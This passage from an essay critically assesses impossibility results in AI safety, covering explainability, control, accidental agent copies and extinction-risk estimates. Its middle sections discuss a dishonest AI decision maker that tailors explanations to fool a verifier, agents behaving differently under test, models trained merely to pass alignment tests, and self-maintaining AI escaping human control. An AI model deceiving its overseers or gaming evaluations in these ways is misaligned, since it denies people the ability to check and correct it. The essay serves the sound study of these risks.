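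Claims about biology are even harder to prove. Dickson argues that, to prove a new virus harmless, researchers would need to simulate its effects on a human body over several years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, which the researchers had chosen for its simplicity.

A commenter on Dickson's post objected that some of the proposals were much narrower, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That seems more achievable, because the designers could list the forbidden sequences without simulating a human body. But the guarantee would cover only the listed sequences, which might not include those of a new pathogen.

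Proofs about software itself have meanwhile become much easier to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic and the startup Theorem announced that Anthropic's AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), such work had previously taken experts years, and Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

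The proofs started from a set of fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 of these tests, for inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible files of that size, so a fuzz test can try only some of them, whereas a proof covers them all. The result also answers part of Alfonseca and colleagues' argument, since the proofs concern ordinary compiled programs and not a specially weakened language.

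These proofs do not show that anyone could do the same for a neural network acting in the open world. Nobody has defined "does not harm people" as precisely as "does not crash". The input to a software library is a file of limited size, whereas the consequences of an AI system's advice depend on who reads it and what they do next. Programmers also divide software into parts with known purposes and can prove each part correct separately, but a trained network consists of billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. Even if someone proved that the software running a network multiplies those numbers correctly and never crashes, the network could still give dangerous advice.

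In *The proof is in the spec*, a post for the verification company Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make the related point that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the model. Ordinary software already has this problem, since a program can meet its specification and still do something its users did not want.

### Can explanations replace proofs?

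A machine-checked proof doesn't require trust in its author. If Claude had written the proofs carelessly or even dishonestly, the checker would still have rejected any invalid step. Where no proof is available, people may instead ask an AI system to explain its decisions. The first of the survey's three new theorems, the unfairness of explainability, concerns the weakness of this approach.

*Impossibility Results in AI* divides the process among three roles. A decision maker reaches a decision, an explainer gives a simplified account of it, and a verifier uses that account to accept or veto the decision. The decision maker and the explainer may be the same system. Brcic and Yampolskiy hold that the only perfectly correct explanation is a full record of the computation, which the verifier cannot understand. Anything simpler leaves several possible explanations. They assume a dishonest decision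 maker that benefits when the verifier accepts a harmful decision, and they call this benefit its malignant gain. Their theorem has two parts:

- (a) Without the full record or an equivalent, the verifier cannot tell which of the explanations that fit the decisions is correct.
- (b) The decision maker's malignant gain increases as it gets better models of the explainer, the verifier and the rewards at stake.

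The "unfairness" is this strategic advantage over the verifier. It is a different matter from the unequal treatment of groups in the fairness theorems. The two can occur together, though, as in a bank whose program has decided four loan applications:

| Applicant | Income | District | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | $20,000 | North | Refused |
| Carla | $25,000 | North | Refused |
| Dev | $45,000 | South | Approved |
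| Eva | $60,000 | South | Approved |

One explanation is that the program refuses anyone who earns less than $30,000. Another is that it refuses everyone from the North district. Both fit all four decisions, so if the program discriminated by district but reported income as the reason, a regulator who saw only the table could not tell.

However, the regulator can submit a fifth application from someone in the North who earns $60,000. The program will approve the loan if it uses only the income rule and refuse it if it uses the district rule. Part (a) therefore holds only for a fixed set of observations. It is close to true by definition, since the explanations it covers are the ones that fit everything the verifier has seen.

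One more test would not exclude every other explanation. If the program refuses the fifth applicant, it might be refusing anyone who lives in the North or earns less than $30,000, and the regulator would need to try a poor applicant from the South. If the program used only ten income bands and five districts, and always treated identical applications alike, 50 applications would reveal its entire policy. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Yampolskiy described a loan system that uses 100 features of each applicant but cites only one or two when it refuses somebody. Even if every feature were a yes or no, there would be about 10³⁰ combinations. A few tests can therefore distinguish between two particular explanations without ruling out all the others. Tests also work only if the program treats test applications like real ones, and Santos-Grueiro's simulated agent near the lava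 shows how that can fail.

For part (b), Brcic and Yampolskiy start from the No Free Lunch theorem. If a decision maker has no information about the explainer, the verifier or the rewards, no strategy can be expected to deceive better than another. But people build decision makers to do useful work, and the information needed for that work can also help a decision maker deceive them. If it writes its own explanations, it can choose the decision and explanation that go best together. If a separate system explains its decisions, the decision maker has to predict that system as well.

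This is plausible but not yet a proof. Brcic and Yampolskiy do not define what makes one model better than another, and the gain does not always increase. If the verifier vetoes every decision, the gain is zero no matter how well the decision maker understands the verifier. Better information would never lower an ideal decision maker's expected gain, and a careful version of part (b) would be limited to that claim. An imperfect decision maker might use the extra information badly.

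Brcic and Yampolskiy also postulate that more harmful decisions can pass as benign when the explanation is much simpler than the process it explains. They propose studying how the worst case changes with the complexity allowed in an explanation.

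## Can people keep full control of an AI system?

Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that an AI system that always does what people tell it to do is also impossible, because nobody can have both complete control of an advanced AI and complete safety from it. If such a system were possible, people might not need to verify it. The survey lists this result as the uncontrollability of AI.

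### Four ways to stop a car

Yampolskiy illustrates his four kinds of control with a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!"

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, such as the shoulder.
- Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a restroom and drives to the next rest stop.
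- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order. It stops at a gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

Yampolskiy thinks that people lose control as the AI takes over more of the judgment, and lose safety if it takes over too little. He describes implicit and aligned control as compromises that guarantee neither control nor safety. But a car that pulls onto the shoulder to stop seems to give its passenger more of both than a car that stops on the highway. The survey defines control as bringing about the states one desires, and the passenger presumably wants to stop without being hit.

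### The order to disobey

In his proof against explicit control, Yampolskiy imagines giving an AI the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order. He models the argument on Gödel's proof and on the liar paradox, "This sentence is false."

The paradox only arises if the order refers to itself. If "Disobey!" means "ignore my last order", a car that has just been told to stop can keep driving. If it means "disobey this order", no behavior satisfies it. Yampolskiy distinguishes this from an order that nobody can fulfill, such as "draw a four-sided triangle", because here following the order also breaks it. In practice, though, the AI can't carry out either order, and it could return an error message, as a calculator does when someone divides by zero. The paradox rules out perfect obedience to every possible order, but it doesn't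 prevent a car from stopping every time someone says "Stop".

*Impossibility Results in AI* notes that the proof also applies to people and to self-control. A soldier could not carry out the order either, and nobody can keep a resolution to break that very resolution. Brcic and Yampolskiy call this counterintuitive and say that a better account of control should at least settle whether people can control themselves. They also leave open whether implicit, aligned and delegated control are possible, although Yampolskiy's earlier paper claims to cover all four kinds.

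That paper's case against delegated control is less formal. It considers a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster". Yampolskiy objects that these would be the wishes of a very different humanity, and that people today might find them unacceptable. He adds that a superintelligent adviser must have different values from ours, because one that shared our values would not be very useful. This doesn't follow. A doctor and a patient can both want the patient to recover, and the doctor's advice is useful because the doctor knows more about medicine.

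Yampolskiy has a better argument that doesn't rely on a paradox. An AI can't give its owner full control and also protect people from a malicious owner, because protecting them would require it to refuse some orders. Still, a car that always stops when told but refuses to drive into a crowd would satisfy most passengers. He accepts that some balance between control and autonomy could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk.

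### Agents copied by accident

The survey's second new theorem concerns an AI agent that is copied by accident. For example, an engineer might move it to another computer and forget to delete the original, or a network failure might split it into two parts that each contain all its code. According to the theorem, neither copy can perfectly control the other if the agent is self-interested, meaning that its rewards depend only on private information about itself. Brcic and Yampolskiy also assume that the copies need the same scarce resource.

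Suppose a delivery robot is rewarded for keeping its own battery charged, and its software runs on two robots that share one charging socket. Each robot then aims to get the socket for itself. Brcic and Yampolskiy argue that neither will follow the other's orders, and that the robots' aims conflict because both are after the same thing. But one robot can control another without its cooperation. If the first robot can lock the door to the charging room, it can get the socket regardless of the second robot's aims. Brcic and Yampolskiy acknowledge that one copy could gain control in certain circumstances, which is hard to reconcile with the theorem.

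A narrower version does hold. If each robot could perfectly control the other, each could ensure that it alone had the socket, which is a contradiction. So at most one can have perfect control. If their circumstances are also exactly alike, each can do whatever the other can, so neither has perfect control. But accidental copies will rarely be in exactly the same circumstances. For example, one may be nearer to the door.

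The conflict disappears if there are two sockets, or it can disappear if the robots have a wider "locus of self", the survey's term for everything whose information goes into an agent's rewards. If both robots get rewards for the total number of parcels delivered, they both gain when the one with the more urgent delivery charges first. Brcic and Yampolskiy say that expanding the locus of self to include new copies could restore alignment between the copies. The copies would then have to recognize each other reliably, or an intruder could pose as one of them.

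According to Brcic and Yampolskiy, identical agents can expect each other to make the same choice, and so cooperate, only in simple situations and under exactly the same conditions. They add that people often fail to cooperate in this way, even though human minds are quite similar. Designers who copy an agent on purpose can instead commit it to cooperation beforehand.

### Processes that an agent does not notice

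The third theorem is that every agent has internal processes it is unaware of. Brcic and Yampolskiy count an agent as aware of a process if it observes the process and has a predictive model of it that is simpler than the process itself. Computing resources are limited and every process uses at least some minimum amount, so an agent can have only finitely many processes. They represent these processes as a graph, with an arrow from each process to any process it is aware of.

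If the arrows never form a loop, the theorem follows at once. Suppose process C steers a car, process B monitors C, and process A monitors B. Nothing monitors A. The designers could add another process to monitor A, but then nothing would monitor the new one, and they cannot keep adding processes forever.

The theorem is in doubt only if processes can monitor each other in a loop. If A and B monitor each other, every process has a monitor. Brcic and Yampolskiy leave open whether such loops can exist, although their proof is meant to cover them. They treat everything in the loop as one larger process and rely on a proposition that no process can be aware of itself. They argue that a self-aware process would have to be aware of its own awareness, then of that awareness, and so on without end.

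But this endless chain arises only if the process has to model itself in full detail, and the survey's definition requires a simplified model. A computer's task manager lists the memory used by every running program, including itself. If it also predicted its own memory use one minute ahead, it would observe and model itself without an infinite chain. The proposition is therefore false under the survey's definition, and the proof fails for loops.

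A stricter theorem might still hold for an agent that had to record every step it took. Each act of recording would be another step to record, so the record could never be complete. Such an agent could not give a full account of itself, but people might still be able to study it from the outside.

### From imperfect control to a ban

Even if these proofs are weak, few people would claim they could control a highly capable AI perfectly. Some critics of AI development conclude that nobody should build one. They argue that a single failure could end humanity, that no method can make failure impossible, and that even a small risk becomes a near certainty if people take it for long enough.

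Yampolskiy accepts the first two steps. He thinks that people can at best hope for "Safer AI", and that this is not enough when everyone's survival is at stake. For such dangers, he writes, "there is no such thing as partial safety." This claim is hard to reconcile with his remark about a beneficial system with limited risk, unless that risk excludes extinction.

Yampolskiy has compared lasting control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. In its reconstruction, Yampolskiy reasons that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a century or more, even while it changed itself and possibly stored parts of its code elsewhere. Extinction, unlike an ordinary security failure, would leave no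 second chance.

The analogy between safe AI and a perpetual motion machine is weaker than it sounds. Conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion machines of any design, but no known law says that every advanced AI must eventually cause a catastrophe. Safety also doesn't require bug-free software. Some bugs, such as printing the wrong date, cause no deaths, and a second safeguard may catch a more dangerous mistake.

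On the same podcast, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that people would develop AI gradually and find countermeasures as problems arose. For example, a personal AI assistant could block manipulative messages from other AI systems, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Koçak and colleagues find that LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about the current state of the technology and both consider extinction unacceptable. They disagree about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from failures, so LeCun could accept every theorem in the survey without changing his mind.

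Remmelt (2023) argues in *The Control Problem* that AI that can maintain itself without people would eventually cause human extinction, a stronger claim than Yampolskiy's. Remmelt borrows the survey's definition of control and adds that a controller has to detect what is happening, predict the consequences and correct any errors, which it can do for only a small fraction of a complex system's effects. Meanwhile, the machines would keep replacing and modifying their parts, and parts whose side effects helped them persist would become more common. Because machines and people need different physical conditions, this process would gradually make the Earth uninhabitable for humans. Remmelt concludes that people should never come close to building such AI.

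This is a possible danger, but controlling something doesn't require tracking all its effects. A thermostat keeps a room within a comfortable range by measuring the temperature, without tracking individual air molecules. To show that control must fail, Remmelt would need to show that harmful changes accumulate faster than people or machines can correct them. The selection argument gives a reason to worry about this, but Remmelt doesn't measure either rate.

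### How much risk is too much?

The preprint of *Impossibility Results in AI* says that probabilistic guarantees are attainable and offers them as an alternative to a ban. It then asks, "how much is enough?" and compares the question to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs anything finite that a person gives up by believing in God.

Treating extinction as an infinite loss can't settle whether to build AI. Any chance that AI will cause extinction would rule out building it, but any chance that AI could prevent extinction from another cause would rule out *not* building it. Comparing the two options therefore requires finite numbers. Suppose that, without AI, people face a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from pandemics. If AI halves that risk but adds a 0.01% risk of its own, the total falls to 0.06%. If AI adds 0.1% instead, the total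 rises to 0.15%. Under a rule that allows no risk from AI, people would reject it in both cases, even though they would be safer with it in the first.

Small yearly risks can also add up. If the chance of a fatal failure is 1% every year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The table compares this with three other possibilities:

| Chance of failure each year | Failure within 100 years | Failure eventually |
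|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 63% | Certain |
| Always 0.01% | 1% | Certain |
| 1% in year 1, then halving every year | 2% | 2% |
| 1% in year 1, 1/2 of that in year 2, 1/3 in year 3, and so on | 5% | Certain |

In the 1% row, safeguards improve only as fast as the dangers grow, so the risk is much the same in the hundredth year as in the first, however much people learn in between.

The 0.01% row applies only if all the world's AI systems together have a 0.01% chance of failure each year. If 1,000 systems each had an independent 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be about 9.5%.

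If the risk of disaster starts at 1% a year and halves every year, humanity has a 98% chance of surviving forever. Imperfect control therefore does not make disaster inevitable, but progress would have to be extraordinary, with the risk falling below one in 100 million by year 21. This could happen if most of the danger came during a short transition, after which people had reliable safeguards and stopped introducing riskier systems. It is much less plausible if developers keep building more capable systems and each one brings new ways to fail.

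Even if the risk falls every year, it may fall too slowly to avoid eventual failure. In the last row, the yearly risks add up without limit, but the chance of failure would take about 7 × 10²⁹ years to reach 50%, far longer than the current age of the universe. So the claim that a system will fail eventually is a poor reason for a decision without an estimate of when.

These calculations also assume that we know the yearly risk. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that our safeguards work permanently and a 50% chance that they leave a 2% yearly risk. The average risk in the first year is again 1%, but the chance of failure within a century is 43%, not 63%, because each safe year makes it more likely that our safeguards work permanently. The eventual chance of failure is 50%, since there is a 50% chance that the safeguards never fail.

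### Safety as continuing work

What people do after they deploy a system partly determines how the risk changes. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that safety is an ongoing challenge that nobody can solve once and for all by verifying some property of a model. He accepts that developers can solve narrow, well-specified problems under restricted conditions, but he thinks general guarantees are unavailable for systems that operate in the open world, where the facts and people's values change.

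In one of his examples, an AI system helps a pharmaceutical company improve how two proteins bind. This may be harmless today, but the same help could be dangerous if a new pathogen turns out to rely on a similar interaction. Großmann makes the same point about guaranteed safe AI, whose numerical guarantees depend on an accurate model of the world.

He also warns that rare failures add up when people use a system very often. An assistant that fails once in 10 million uses will fail about 10 times a day if people use it 100 million times a day. He therefore wants institutions to keep monitoring the effects of AI and become more resilient, rather than wait for a complete solution to alignment.

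This answer seems right for failures that people can survive and learn from. Banks didn't need a final solution to fraud before they opened, because they could respond to each new kind. The answer is weaker against Yampolskiy's worry, which is a failure after which nobody could repair anything. In that case, continuing work only helps if earlier, smaller failures give enough warning.

### How well can anyone measure the risk today?

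A probabilistic guarantee needs a probability, or at least an upper limit on one, which current safety assessments rarely provide. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses words rather than numbers for its main claims. It describes Anthropic's models as "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, unknown severe and pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from such misalignment as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". These judgments may be sensible, but nobody can multiply them to calculate a yearly risk.

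Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low as of July 2026. But they thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

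The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Their reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement. If the models are safe mainly because they are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the argument weakens as models become more capable, and the yearly risk could rise instead of halving unless safeguards improve enough to compensate.

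METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, covered another danger, AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) explains why more precise estimates are hard to get. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results from alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them. Cotra thinks it is difficult to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months, let alone a century.
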